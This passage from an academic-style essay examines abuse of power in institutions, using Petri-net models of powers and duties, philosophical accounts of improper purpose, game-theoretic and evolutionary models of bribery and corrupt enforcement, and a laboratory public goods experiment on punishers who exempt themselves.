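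In Marino and colleagues' running example, an owner leaves goods with a broker who has a contract to sell them for her. The owner can instruct the broker to sell or terminate the arrangement. A creditor of the broker can put him into bankruptcy and then seize the goods. The example is loosely inspired by a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. The collection's owner left it with a franchise that later changed hands, and alleged that neither payment nor the collection came back. Marino and colleagues simplify the law by assuming that the goods become part of the bankrupt broker's estate and that his mandate to sell ends with the bankruptcy.

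They represent what people can physically do with a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move between "places". One place holds a token while the goods are in the shop, and another holds a token while the broker's mandate is active. Events, which they call transitions, take tokens from some places and add them to others. A transition is enabled if each place it draws on holds enough tokens. When it occurs, the number of tokens in each place p changes from $M(p)$ to

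$$M'(p) = M(p) - W(p,t) + W(t,p)$$

where $W(p,t)$ is the number of tokens that transition t takes from p and $W(t,p)$ is the number it puts there. A sale takes the goods token, so the broker cannot sell the same goods twice. A transition can also check for a token without using it up, by taking it and putting it straight back. The sale checks the mandate token in this way, and it also requires that the owner has given her instruction.

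Each transition t has a list of agents who can perform it. An agent a is able to perform t, written $\mathrm{can}_M(a,t)$, if a is on the list and t is enabled. Nobody has to perform an enabled transition, so the broker can leave the goods on the shelf indefinitely.

Alongside the net, the model keeps a list I of the powers and duties that are currently active. A policy switches them on and off as events occur. After event t, the new list is

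$$I' = (I \setminus \mathrm{Deact}(t)) \cup \mathrm{Act}(t)$$

which means that the model first removes everything t switches off and then adds everything t switches on. The policy for the consignment is as follows.

| Event | Switches on | Switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Owner's powers to instruct and to terminate; broker's power to sell; creditor's power to put the broker into bankruptcy | Nothing |
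| Owner instructs | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Broker sells | Nothing | Broker's duty to sell |
| Owner terminates | Nothing | Broker's power to sell; owner's power to terminate |
| Broker goes bankrupt | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell; creditor's power to put the broker into bankruptcy |
| Creditor seizes | Nothing | Creditor's power to seize |

Marino and colleagues then apply two tests to every combination of tokens and active positions that the process can reach. *Groundedness* requires that whoever holds an active power or duty can carry it out, either now or after further events. *Legitimacy* requires that whatever an agent can do now, the agent also has the power to do. In the consignment example, where each power covers a single act, this is

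$$\mathrm{can}_M(a,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{pow}(a,t) \in I$$

The starting position passes both tests. The broker has the power to sell but cannot yet sell, because the owner has not instructed him. His power is still grounded because she may instruct him later.

### The consignment goes wrong

Suppose the owner gives the instruction and the broker sells the goods. The sale uses up the goods token and ends the broker's duty to sell, but nothing ends his power, which is ungrounded once the goods are gone. This is probably the least serious fault, since he has nothing left to sell. It could matter if the owner later left other goods in the shop and the broker claimed that his old authority covered them.

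Now suppose that the owner gives the instruction and the broker goes bankrupt before he sells anything. Bankruptcy removes his power to sell, but the goods are still in the shop and the mandate token is still in place. He is therefore still physically able to sell the goods without having the power to do so, which fails the test of legitimacy. Under the policy table, bankruptcy does not remove his duty to sell, so he now has a duty to do something he has no power to do. Neither test detects this by itself, and groundedness allows it because he is physically able to sell.

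If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker can no longer sell them but still has a duty to do so. He will therefore breach this duty whatever he does, and the owner has a claim that nobody can satisfy. Marino and colleagues compare such situations to giving someone freedom of movement in a building whose barriers stop them from leaving. The same fault appears without bankruptcy if the owner gives the instruction and then terminates the arrangement, because termination uses up the mandate token but does not end the duty.

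These faults can arise even when everyone follows the rules. They depend on the order in which the owner, the broker and the creditor act, so a designer who checks only the expected order might miss them. With the model, the designer can check every order, and for a bounded net with finitely many powers and duties the number of cases is finite.

The tests detect much less of the abuse described above. They would find the suspended clerk who can still use her stamp. A broker who never sells passes both tests, since groundedness requires only that he be able to sell. The stamp on the diesel is harder to represent, because the model includes powers and duties but no permissions. If stamping is a single transition, the clerk has the power to perform it, and the tests miss the stamped diesel. A designer could split the transition into "stamp a catalytic car" and "stamp a diesel" and give her power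 only over the former. The model would then detect the bad stamp, but as an act without power rather than as the misuse of a power. Makinson's example of the priest was meant to preserve that distinction.

### Repairs to the rules and to the world

The policy only updates the list of powers and duties after each event and never prevents an event, so the same sequences of events are possible whatever policy the designer writes. Marino and colleagues prove this as a lemma and use it to work out which faults a change of rules can repair.

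A power or duty that its holder can never carry out is a fault in the rules, and the designer can fix it by adding a rule that ends it in time. When someone has an ability without the power to use it, the designer has to change what people can do. Giving the bankrupt broker back his power to sell would make him pass the test, but it would only authorise the fault. Marino and colleagues therefore accept only repairs that remove abilities, powers or duties, unless there is an independent reason to add some. They also require the repaired process to keep its intended outcomes, because a process in which nobody can do anything passes both tests.

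Their repair of the consignment adds a rule that a sale ends the broker's power to sell. It also changes the net so that selling, terminating and going bankrupt each use up the mandate token. Each of these events now ends the broker's duty and all the initial powers. A bankrupt broker can therefore no longer sell, and every reachable situation passes both tests. The goods can still end up sold or seized, and the owner can still terminate the arrangement.

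Because there is only one mandate token, this repair also means that a broker who has sold the goods can no longer go bankrupt. Real brokers can, and the owner would then worry about being paid. The policy contains no duty to pay her, although the Lego owner complained about missing payment as well as missing goods. So passing the tests shows that the powers, duties and abilities in the model fit together, but not that the model includes the ones that matter.

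Removing a token from a diagram is also much easier than stopping a person. Somebody has to change the locks or take the goods away in a shop, or, in software, cancel the broker program's credentials as well as record that its authority has ended.

### Void acts and wrongful acts

Suppose nobody changes the locks, and the bankrupt broker sells the goods to a customer who doesn't know about the bankruptcy. The model records that the goods are gone and ends the broker's duty to sell, but it does not determine whether the customer now owns them. Other researchers have taken opposite approaches to acts performed without power.

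Like the NetBill rules, *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt treats acts by agents without the required power as void. For example, if someone without the power to close a meeting bangs a mallet on the table, the meeting continues.

In eFLINT, a programming language for legal norms, an institutional action that is not permitted still takes effect, and the program records a violation. The language has worked this way since its third version, according to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025). In the paper's auction example, only the auctioneer is supposed to put an object up for bidding, but if a bidder does it, the object still goes on display.

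Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this default to keep permission separate from power. They also argue that no system can prevent every violation, partly because people interpret norms differently, so a system needs to let violations happen and respond to them. But the default treats a bidder with no authority the same way as an auctioneer who breaks a rule. A designer who wants the bidder's act to be void has to write the condition into the act's effect, so that the object goes on display only if an auctioneer acts.

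Neither default suits every case, because the choice determines who bears a loss. A bankrupt broker probably cannot repay anybody. If the sale is void, the customer has paid for goods that belong to someone else. If it is valid, the customer keeps the goods, and the owner or the creditor has only a claim against the broker. English law has changed its rule for a similar situation, in which an agent sells goods after the owner has withdrawn her consent. Under the *Factors Act 1889*, the sale is still valid if the buyer did not know that the consent had ended. Parliament first introduced this rule in 1877 to override the 1868 decision in *Fuentes v. Montis*, according to an annotated version of the Act published by PacLII, a database of Pacific island law.

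This rule makes the agent's power depend on what the buyer knows. A designer can still write it as a counts-as rule, in which a sale by such an agent to a buyer without notice counts as a transfer of ownership. But the designer then has to look at the buyer as well as the agent to decide whether the agent has the power.

The remedies depend on whether the institution treats the sale as void. A void sale does not transfer ownership, so nobody has to reverse it. The rightful owner needs a court to confirm that the sale was void and somebody to recover the goods, and the customer needs a claim against the broker. Revoking the broker's power to sell would achieve nothing, because he has already lost it, but he still has the key to the shop.

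The diesel's stamp is valid but wrongful, so the car still counts as an ecological vehicle until someone with the power to do so revokes the stamp. The town needs to revoke the stamp to change the car's status and punish the clerk to discourage her from stamping more diesels. It also has to decide what to do about a later owner who bought the car because of its stamp.

German administrative law has rules for both situations. An official decision is void if it has a very grave and obvious error, and the authority can declare this at any time. Most other unlawful decisions remain effective until the authority withdraws them. If the authority withdraws an unlawful permit, it may have to compensate a holder who reasonably relied on it. It normally has only a year to withdraw the permit after learning of the grounds for doing so. Someone who got the permit through bribery cannot claim to have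 relied on it and so gets no compensation, and the one-year limit does not apply.

### Improper purpose

If these remedies depended only on the conditions in the rules, none of them would apply to the clerk who keeps recalling the editor's car. In *Abuse of Power*, the philosopher Dorsey (2025) gives an account that explains what she does wrong. He begins with Rod Blagojevich, the governor of Illinois, who had the power to fill the Senate seat that Barack Obama left when he became president. According to investigators, Blagojevich tried to sell the seat to the highest bidder. The state legislature impeached him, and the first article of impeachment accused him of abusing the power of his office.

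Dorsey argues that people can abuse power without benefiting themselves. Blagojevich acted for his own benefit, but an employer who forces an employee to embezzle money for the employer's friend abuses power just as much. Using power against the aims of the people subject to it is not always an abuse either, because a judge does this when imposing the sentence that the law requires.

Immorality isn't the right test for abuse of power either. A senator who pushes for very unjust tax cuts may be doing something terrible without abusing power, because this is the kind of thing senators have the power to do. Dorsey contrasts the senator with an employer whose employee is sceptical of medicine and refuses a routine procedure that would save his child's life. The employer threatens him with a bad performance review unless he takes the child to a doctor. Dorsey thinks the threat may well be right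 but is still an abuse of power, because performance reviews exist for the good of the firm.

On his account, someone abuses power over another person by using it in a way "not foreseeably correlated" with promoting the point of their relationship. The power must come from a social practice, such as government, employment or baseball. The point of the power is its function in that practice, which may differ from the motives of anyone involved. For example, an umpire may only want to be paid, but umpires have power over pitchers because the game needs an authority on balls and strikes.

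Dorsey uses foreseeability rather than intention because of two cases. An official who makes every decision to get reelected may still govern well, and in that case doesn't abuse power. A delusional dictator who spends all the nation's money on a palace for himself in the Alps does abuse power, even if he sincerely believes the nation benefits, because no sensible person would expect it to. A lawyer who harms a client through an honest mistake doesn't abuse power, because the lawyer reasonably expected to help.

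If this is right, checking whether an official met the conditions in a rule is a poor test of abuse. The test treats honest mistakes as abuse, because a clerk who stamps a diesel after misreading a technical manual produces the same input as one who does it for money. It also misses abuses that meet the conditions, such as the recalls of the editor's car. Dorsey adds that breaking a rule need not be an abuse. A manager may skip the reports on employees that a rule requires every thirty days because she knows that they slow down the work. Following a badly designed code of conduct can even be an abuse, if the official can foresee that it will defeat the purpose of the office. These last cases are a problem for the definition used so far, which counts any use of power against its conditions as abuse. That broader definition is still convenient for designers, who have to find violations before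 anyone can ask why they happened, but "misuse" might be a better word for the harmless violations.

A defender of rules could try to add purposes to the conditions. The town could forbid recalls "for the purpose of retaliation", and a logician could represent that purpose with one more letter. But the list of improper purposes has no natural end, and the employer's threat shows that it would have to include some admirable ones. It is more promising to state the proper purpose and ask whether the act serves it, which is roughly what the goal in the definition of delegated power is for. One could write this version of Dorsey's test as

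$$P(g \mid z, K) \geq \theta$$

where g is that the act promotes the purpose of the office, z is the act, K is what the official can reasonably believe, and θ is a threshold. An act that falls below the threshold is an abuse.

The threshold is necessary because of cases like Blagojevich's. Selling the seat would have filled it, so the sale had some connection with the purpose of his power. Dorsey replies that the connection must be sufficient for the practice in question. That seems right, but someone must then judge how much connection is sufficient for a governor or a car inspector, and the formula doesn't help with that judgment.

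Courts also judge officials' purposes. CLIC's *Frustrating legislative purpose & achieving improper purpose* explains that under Hong Kong law, a decision that contravenes the purpose of a power is an invalid exercise of that power, whether the official had a bad motive or made an honest mistake. If the legislation doesn't state the purpose, the courts work it out. This rule is compatible with Dorsey's treatment of the mistaken lawyer. A court reviewing a decision has to settle whether it should stand, and a mistake harms the person affected as much as a bad motive does. Dorsey's test is better suited to deciding whether to blame or remove the official.

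European Union courts look for evidence of purpose in the facts around the decision. In the case of the Commission official Hans Scheuer, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the court required "objective, relevant and consistent evidence" that the authority had acted for purposes other than those it stated. A later judgment on state aid, also in Lexploria, required the improper end to be the exclusive or main purpose of the measure. The clerk could answer such a challenge by showing that she mainly wanted to check a doubtful converter, even if she enjoyed annoying the editor.

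Evidence of this kind rarely comes from a single act. One recall of the editor's car looks like any other, but five in a year, when most owners get none, need an explanation. The court can check whether the official also recalled other cars of the same model. A logical model could help if it kept a history of her decisions and her recorded reasons, but it would compare cases rather than check whether the conditions for each recall were true.

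Bribery is a difficult case for Dorsey's account. He thinks that a city councillor who takes a bribe but still votes as he judges best is corrupt without abusing his power, since the vote serves the purpose of the office, but that an umpire who won't call a strike until the pitcher pays him does abuse his power. The clerk is like the councillor if she accepts money for a stamp she would have given the same day anyway, and like the umpire if she lets the car wait until the owner pays. In both cases a catalytic car ends up with a stamp, and the beliefs and goals of the system agree. Other owners see only that people who pay get their stamps, so they may start bringing money in either case.

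## Game-theoretic and evolutionary models of corrupt enforcement

An owner who sees others bribing the clerk for their stamps has to decide whether to offer a bribe too, and the clerk has to decide whether to take it. Game theory studies choices like these, where each person's decision depends on what the other is likely to do. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies.

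### Punishers who cannot be bribed

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes a warehouse whose designer programs all the robots to return each tool after use. Another company then sends in a robot that saves time by leaving tools wherever it finishes with them. The designer cannot reprogram this robot, but she can program some of her own robots to punish it.

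In the simplest example, agents meet in random pairs, and each can follow the rule or exploit the other. If both follow it, each gets 2. If both exploit, each gets −5. If only one exploits, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent gets more by exploiting, but both get more if they both follow the rule than if they both exploit.

A punishing agent exploits anyone it has detected breaking the rule. A rule-breaker therefore gets 10 from meeting an ordinary agent but −5 from meeting a punisher. If $f$ is the proportion of punishers among the agents it may meet, breaking the rule is a bad idea when

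$$10(1-f) - 5f < 2, \quad \text{that is, when } f > \tfrac{8}{15}$$

So more than half of the agents have to be punishers, which is a very large share. A harsher punishment would reduce it, and a different rule can too. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a variant in which two agents who follow the rule get 0 each instead of 2. Their condition then requires more than two-thirds of the agents to be punishers. But if the rule instead requires one agent to give way and lets the other take the 10, the total payoff is the same and just over a third is enough. The agent who takes the 10 has no reason to deviate, and the agent who gives way gains only 5 by refusing. Agents are assigned to the two positions at random, so the rule is also fair over many meetings.

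If the other designers know about the punishers and want their own agents to do well, they will program those agents to obey, and punishment will never occur. This requires the threat to be certain, so Brafman and Tennenholtz make the punishing behaviour "hardwired" and assume that the designer's agents always follow instructions.

Suppose instead that punishers can take bribes. When a punisher punishes a rule-breaker, each gets −5. If the rule-breaker pays the punisher 6 to behave like an ordinary agent, the rule-breaker ends up with 4 and the punisher with −4. Both prefer this to the punishment, and the rule-breaker also prefers it to the 2 it would have got by obeying. Adding more punishers would then achieve nothing, because rule-breakers could bribe them too.

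### Enforcers who predict their supervisor

*Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) treats enforcers as autonomous, because a designer can hardwire her own robots but not a police force or programs that belong to other companies. In its model, ordinary agents are bound by norms, "defender agents" have the duty to monitor violations and apply sanctions, and a normative system issues the norms and monitors the defenders.

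Their companion paper, *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, shows how each party predicts the next one's reaction. In one example, a user wants to download a file from a server in a file-sharing community. The community's central authority has ordered the provider who runs the server not to treat such downloads as violations, but the provider would rather forbid them and punish the user.

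The user has to work out what the provider will do, and this depends on what the provider expects from the central authority. Nobody watches the authority, so it can act on its own goals without predicting anyone's reaction. The user can therefore start there and work back:

1. If the provider punishes the user, the authority will count this as a violation by the provider.
2. The provider cares more about avoiding that than about keeping the user out, so it will not punish the user.
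3. The user can therefore download the file safely, and does so.

Game theorists call this method backward induction. The agents in this model rank their goals and desires instead of adding up numerical payoffs. Each agent chooses the decision that leaves its less important goals and desires unmet.

The result reverses if the provider believes that the user is a hacker who will damage the server. The provider then punishes the user, even though it expects the authority to regard it as a violator, because it ranks protecting the server above staying out of trouble. This defiance seems reasonable, but a provider that a rival had paid to shut the user out could reason in the same way. Supervision works only on enforcers who care more about the supervisor's reaction than about what they would gain by disobeying.

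Boella and van der Torre also define the authority's order by what the provider does, since a norm that nobody enforces has no effect. A provider that publishes a generous policy and then punishes the people who rely on it does not comply with the order.

*An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007) describes agents who try to profit from breaking norms, including by bribery. Some officials have a conditional goal of not punishing anyone who bribes them. If members of a community must contribute disk space, for example, a member can profit by bribing an official for less than the space costs. An offender might also escape punishment by getting elected to a parliament whose members have immunity, or by attacking the system's computers so that it has to deal with the attack first. Another way is to commit a second, lesser offence, if the system would punish that one first and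 then be unwilling to impose further sanctions.

For simplicity, this later model combines all the officials into a single agent, whose goals reflect those of its judges and police. A bribed police officer is therefore indistinguishable from a legal system that has decided to be lenient. Describing the officer as betraying the system requires the separate parties of the 2003 model.

But in that model, nobody supervises the highest authority. Boella and van der Torre's definitions allow another level above it, but the new top level would also have no supervisor.

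### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal wrote that there was no point in setting guards over wives, because nobody could trust the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He noted that if every guardian needs a guardian, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of them.

Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains illegal moves such as taking a bribe. Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Hurwicz objects to calling such an equilibrium self-enforcing when only legal moves have been considered, since a player may still gain by making an illegal one. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves in the true game are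 less attractive than the legal ones. He doesn't require this to hold for every way other people might behave, since someone who would normally obey the law may lose by obeying it if everyone else is breaking it.

Hurwicz then argues that the chain of guardians can end in several ways. Sometimes a physical device enforces the rule, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. The chain can also end with people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to influence the guardians below them. He calls these people "intervenors" and thinks that they exist but are perhaps rare.

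Voters can end the chain of supervision without being unusually virtuous. If elected supervisors ignore police corruption, the citizens it harms can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a selfish reason to control the police. But voters first have to find out about the corruption, and each has little reason to make the effort because one vote rarely changes an election. They may be least willing to try when corruption has been rare for years.

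Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Every guard is watched, so no fourth is needed. He says the circle works if watching someone makes them honest, but the circle alone doesn't determine whether it will. If each guard expects the guard watching them to report a theft, all three have reason to stay honest. If they have agreed to share the treasure, no guard expects a report, and that arrangement may be just as stable.

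The economist Roger Myerson (2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory in *Fundamental theory of institutions* and suggests analysing enforcement with "curb sets". A curb set is a collection of strategies that nobody has a reason to leave as long as they expect everyone else to stay within it. A game can have more than one curb set, and anything that leads people to expect the same behaviour from each other can affect which one they end up in. One police force could therefore be honest and another corrupt even if both had the same rules and pay.

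In Hurwicz's last example, officials enforce the law out of ambition. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then organised a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials were unelected, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz doesn't claim that self-interest always has this result, and he mentions Prohibition as a law that was never effectively enforced. The sting also depended on somebody outside the agency who would reward the officials for exposing the corruption.

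### The price of a bribe

An example with invented figures shows how these incentives interact. Suppose an officer catches a driver breaking the smog ban. The fine is 100, and the officer gets a reward of 10 for reporting the driver. If the officer takes a bribe instead, someone finds out with probability $q$, and the officer then pays a penalty of 300 while the driver pays no penalty. Both care only about money.

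The driver will pay up to 100 to avoid the fine. An officer who takes the bribe gives up the reward of 10 and loses 300$q$ on average, so the bribe has to cover both. No bribe suits them both when

$$10 + 300q \geq 100, \quad \text{that is, when } q \geq 0.3$$

If the chance of detection is 0.1, for example, the officer would want at least 40 and the driver would pay up to 100, so they can agree on any price in that range.

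The town could raise the officer's reward to 40. This prevents bribery when $40 + 300q \geq 100$, so a detection chance of 0.2 is enough. However, the officer also gets the reward for accusing a driver who did nothing wrong. Suppose the penalty for a false accusation is also 300 and the chance of detecting it is $d$. False accusations are then profitable whenever the reward is more than $300d$.

| Reward for a report | Chance of detecting a bribe needed to block bribery | Chance of detecting a false accusation needed to make it unprofitable |
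|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.33 |

The two chances always add up to one third, the fine divided by the penalty. Changing the reward only shifts monitoring from one kind to the other. To reduce the total, the town has to lower the fine or raise the penalties.

A higher reward for reports may still be worthwhile in a town with a good appeals process, because a falsely accused driver has reason to complain, while both parties to a bribe want to hide it. Without such a process, a higher reward also makes extortion easier, because an officer who would profit from a false report can credibly threaten an innocent driver with one and demand money not to file it.

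The town could also punish the driver for paying. If the driver faces a penalty of 200 when the bribe is discovered, the most the driver will offer falls to $100 - 200q$, and a detection chance $q$ of 0.18 is enough to block bribery. But the penalty may also lower $q$, since a driver who would be punished for the bribe is unlikely to report it.

So far the person who detects bribes has been honest. Suppose that a supervisor catches the officer but is also open to bribery. The officer now stands to lose 300, so the supervisor can ask for three times as much as the driver would have paid. If the supervisor works on the officer's original terms, with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 300, blocking this second bribe requires

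$$10 + 300q' \geq 300, \quad \text{that is, } q' \geq 0.97$$

where $q'$ is the chance that someone catches the supervisor. If the town can only manage a chance of 0.3, it has to raise the supervisor's penalty to about 967, and the penalty for the supervisor's own supervisor to about 3,190. Each penalty becomes the stake for the next bribe. Penalties of this kind soon exceed what anyone could pay, so adding more supervisors of the same sort is a poor solution to the regress.

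Hurwicz's ambitious officials are a better solution. If exposing the officer would earn the supervisor a promotion worth more than 300, the officer cannot afford a large enough bribe, even if nobody watches the supervisor. Honesty also helps. If an officer would need another 60 to overcome a bad conscience, a detection chance of only 0.1 is enough to deter them, so recruiting such people may be cheaper than monitoring the others.

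### When strategies spread by imitation

Real people may not do such calculations. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that strategies with higher payoffs become more common, for instance because people copy their more successful neighbours. Researchers can then ask whether honest enforcement can survive for long, not just whether it would be rational on one occasion.

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) simulates a population of 100 people who meet in random groups of five. Each person can contribute 1 to a common project. Contributions are tripled and shared equally among everyone in the group, so a contributor gets back only 0.6 from their own contribution. Everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each person gains by letting the others contribute instead. People can also stay out of the project and take a small fixed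 payoff.

Players can punish free-riders, who don't contribute, in two ways. Peer-punishers contribute and also fine free-riders directly, paying 0.7 to impose a fine of 0.7. Pool-punishers contribute and pay 0.7 to a central authority, which fines anyone who has not paid it, including peer-punishers. In an earlier model without corruption, by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, pool-punishers take over the population.

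Abdallah and colleagues add "corruptors", who contribute nothing and pay the authority a bribe of 0.35 to avoid its fines. They later add hybrid punishers, who pay the authority and also punish free-riders directly. The long-run share of each strategy depends heavily on how severe the central fines are.

| Strategy | Weak central fines | Strong central fines | Strong central fines, with hybrids |
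|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes but does not punish | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Free-rider | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Stays out | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Pool-punisher | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Peer-punisher | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Corruptor | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Hybrid punisher | not included | not included | 96% |

Stronger fines make corruption worse because they drive out peer-punishers, the only people who were punishing corruptors. Peer-punishers, unlike corruptors, have not paid the authority to avoid fines. The hybrids do pay the authority, so it does not fine them. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that central enforcement works best when citizens can also act against people who harm the public good.

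The exact point at which stronger fines become harmful depends on the size of the population and of the groups. In the calculation for long-run shares, the shift comes when the fine from a single pool-punisher exceeds

$$\frac{M-1}{N-1}\,G$$

where $M$ is the number of people, $N$ is the size of a group and $G$ is the payment to the authority. With the figures above, this is about 17.3, although a sample simulation with random changes of strategy already shows cooperation getting worse at a fine of 7.

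A more serious limitation is that the bribe stays at 0.35 however large the fine becomes. In the driver example, a larger fine lets the officer demand a larger bribe. A pool-punisher pays 1.7 and gets 0.6 back, for a net cost of 1.1, so a corruptor would do worse than a pool-punisher if the bribe exceeded 1.1. If the authority raised the bribe along with the fine, severe fines might not help corruptors at all.

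The authority in this model also has no strategy of its own. It takes every bribe, and no honest official can replace a corrupt one. The peer-punishers are ordinary citizens who never take bribes, like the incorruptible punishers in the warehouse. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why many authoritarian states provide few public goods, but these states differ from democracies in so many other ways that the model is weak evidence for this explanation.

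Even the hybrids are not perfectly secure, because they have the same payoff as pool-punishers when there are no free-riders left to punish. The population can then drift towards pool-punishers by chance, and when it does, corruptors and free-riders come back. Hurwicz's voters could have the same problem if they stop watching their officials once corruption is rare. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that institutions might respond by penalising people who do no more than pay their taxes, and note that many justice systems fine citizens who do not register for jury duty.

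*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) uses "corruption" in a different sense, for punishers who free-ride with impunity while punishing others for free-riding. In earlier models, such punishers could keep everyone else cooperating, because this privilege gave them a reason to punish even though punishing lowered their own payoff. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin find that small payments from cooperators to punishers can break up these corrupt societies and let honest punishment spread. The resulting honest societies are very stable and have higher wellbeing, even if some people remain more powerful than others.

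This supports paying enforcers, but the form of payment probably matters. An officer who gets 40 for each report gains from false accusations. Money from cooperators doesn't obviously create this incentive, because a punisher earns more when more people cooperate. A town that copied this arrangement would pay its officers a salary from taxes rather than a share of the fines.

A more recent model, *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), makes the payment a tax. Its institution doesn't fine anyone. It decides who has a good reputation, and people called discriminators help only those who do. Helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the recipient a benefit $b$. Some people cheat by evading the tax and never helping anyone, and they may still get a good reputation through the institution's mistakes. For an institution with one member, and a rule that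 approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, the discriminators can resist these cheats if $b/c$ is greater than

$$1 + \frac{2u(1-\delta)}{1 - r - 2u(1-\delta)}$$

where $r$ is the tax rate, $u$ is the rate of mistaken judgments and $\delta$ is the chance of detecting a tax evader. With a tax of 10%, mistakes in 5% of judgments and a detection chance of one half, the benefit of help only has to exceed its cost by about 6%. If $1-r$ is less than $2u(1-\delta)$, no benefit is large enough.

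The cheats could also bribe the institution for a good reputation, in which case they would no longer need to wait for a mistake. The paper therefore considers penalties for members who accept bribes. Ignoring mistakes, someone with a bought reputation receives $b$ without paying tax or helping anyone, while an honest person keeps $(1-r)(b-c)$. Buying a reputation is therefore a bad deal only if the bribe costs more than

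$$c + r(b-c)$$

which is the cost of helping plus the tax. As with the officer and the driver, a penalty on the official protects the institution by pushing the price above what the other party would pay. A higher tax has a mixed effect, because it can pay for better judges but also gives people more to save by bribing them.

In all these cases the person who pays is trying to escape the consequences of breaking a rule. But officials also demand "harassment bribes" for services to which people are legally entitled, such as a stamp for a car that has a catalytic converter. Some countries punish both parties equally for these bribes, while others punish the official more heavily. Verma and Sengupta (2015), in *Bribe and Punishment*, compare the two policies and find that punishing officials more heavily can reduce bribery. The reduction is smaller if people adopt an alternative strategy with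 a probability proportional to its payoff, and Verma and Sengupta conclude that changing the law to punish officials more heavily may not be enough.

Bribery also depends on who influences whom. In *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks* (Verma, Nandi and Sengupta, 2017), officials and citizens have fixed sets of contacts instead of meeting at random, which makes harassment bribes much less common. The number of contacts has an optimal range, so adding more does not always reduce bribery further. A government cannot easily choose the network or how people update their strategies. A reform that works well in one of these models could therefore do little in a town where people imitate each other differently or rarely hear what happened to a neighbour who complained.

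## Laboratory experiments with people given power to punish

Anyone who models bribery has to make assumptions about how officials and citizens respond to payoffs. Experimental economists instead pay people to play similar games and record what they do. Many of these experiments use the public goods game, which Abdallah and colleagues also simulated. In this game, players can contribute to a common fund or free-ride on it.

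### One round of the game

Suppose four people each start with 20 tokens. The experimenter doubles whatever they put into a shared fund and divides it equally among them. Each person ends up with 40 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But contributors get back only half of each token they put in, so someone who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 50, and the others get 30.

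When people play this game repeatedly, they tend to contribute about half of what they have at first and then less over time. Letting members punish free-riders helps, but many people would rather leave punishment to others, and those who do punish may face revenge. Experimenters can avoid both problems by giving one player the power to punish for the whole group, as a rough stand-in for a police force or a court.

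In most earlier experiments this player had little opportunity for abuse. The punisher was either an outsider who gained nothing from the fund or a member whom the experimenter replaced at random every round. Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, instead gave one randomly chosen member of each group the power to punish for all thirty rounds. Member i's payoff in a round was

$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.5\sum_j c_j - s_i$$

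where $c_i$ is the member's contribution, the sum covers all four members, and $s_i$ is the number of tokens the punisher takes away. Nobody could take tokens from the punisher.

Suppose A contributes 18 tokens, B and C contribute 20 each, and D, the punisher, contributes 5. The fund pays everyone 31.5, so A has 33.5, B and C have 31.5, and D has 46.5. D then takes 10 tokens from A for contributing too little, even though A contributed more than three times as much as D. This leaves A with 23.5.

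### Punishers who exempt themselves

Hoeft and Mill count this as abuse of power. They define the norm a punisher imposes as the highest contribution that the punisher still punishes. The amount of abuse is the gap between that norm and the punisher's own contribution. In the example, D imposes a norm of 18 and contributes 5, so the amount of abuse is 13.

The experiment had 384 participants in Bonn, in 96 groups of four. Half of the punishers could take away up to 30 tokens a round, just enough to cancel the 10 tokens that each of the other three members could gain by free-riding. The other half could take away up to 120, enough to leave the other three with nothing. Punishing cost the punisher nothing, and unused punishment tokens were worthless. At each level of power, members of half the groups saw what each of the others had contributed, while members of the rest saw only the total.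 In all groups, nobody except the punisher saw how much the punisher took from other members.

| Punisher's power | Contributions | Abused at least once | Abused in more than 10 of 30 rounds | Average abuse, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hidden | 88% | 71% | 7.2 |
| Low | Visible | 83% | 54% | 5.8 |
| High | Hidden | 83% | 79% | 8.5 |
| High | Visible | 79% | 42% | 4.0 |

Overall, 83% of punishers abused their power at least once in thirty rounds. A well-meaning punisher could be counted among them by matching last round's contributions while pushing everybody to give more, so the share who abused their power in more than ten rounds is more informative. That share was a majority in three of the four versions.

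With contributions hidden, high power didn't significantly raise the average frequency of abuse, but abuse rose by about 0.17 tokens a round under high power, compared with 0.07 under low power. Making contributions visible roughly halved the amount of abuse by high-power punishers, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change the average under low power.

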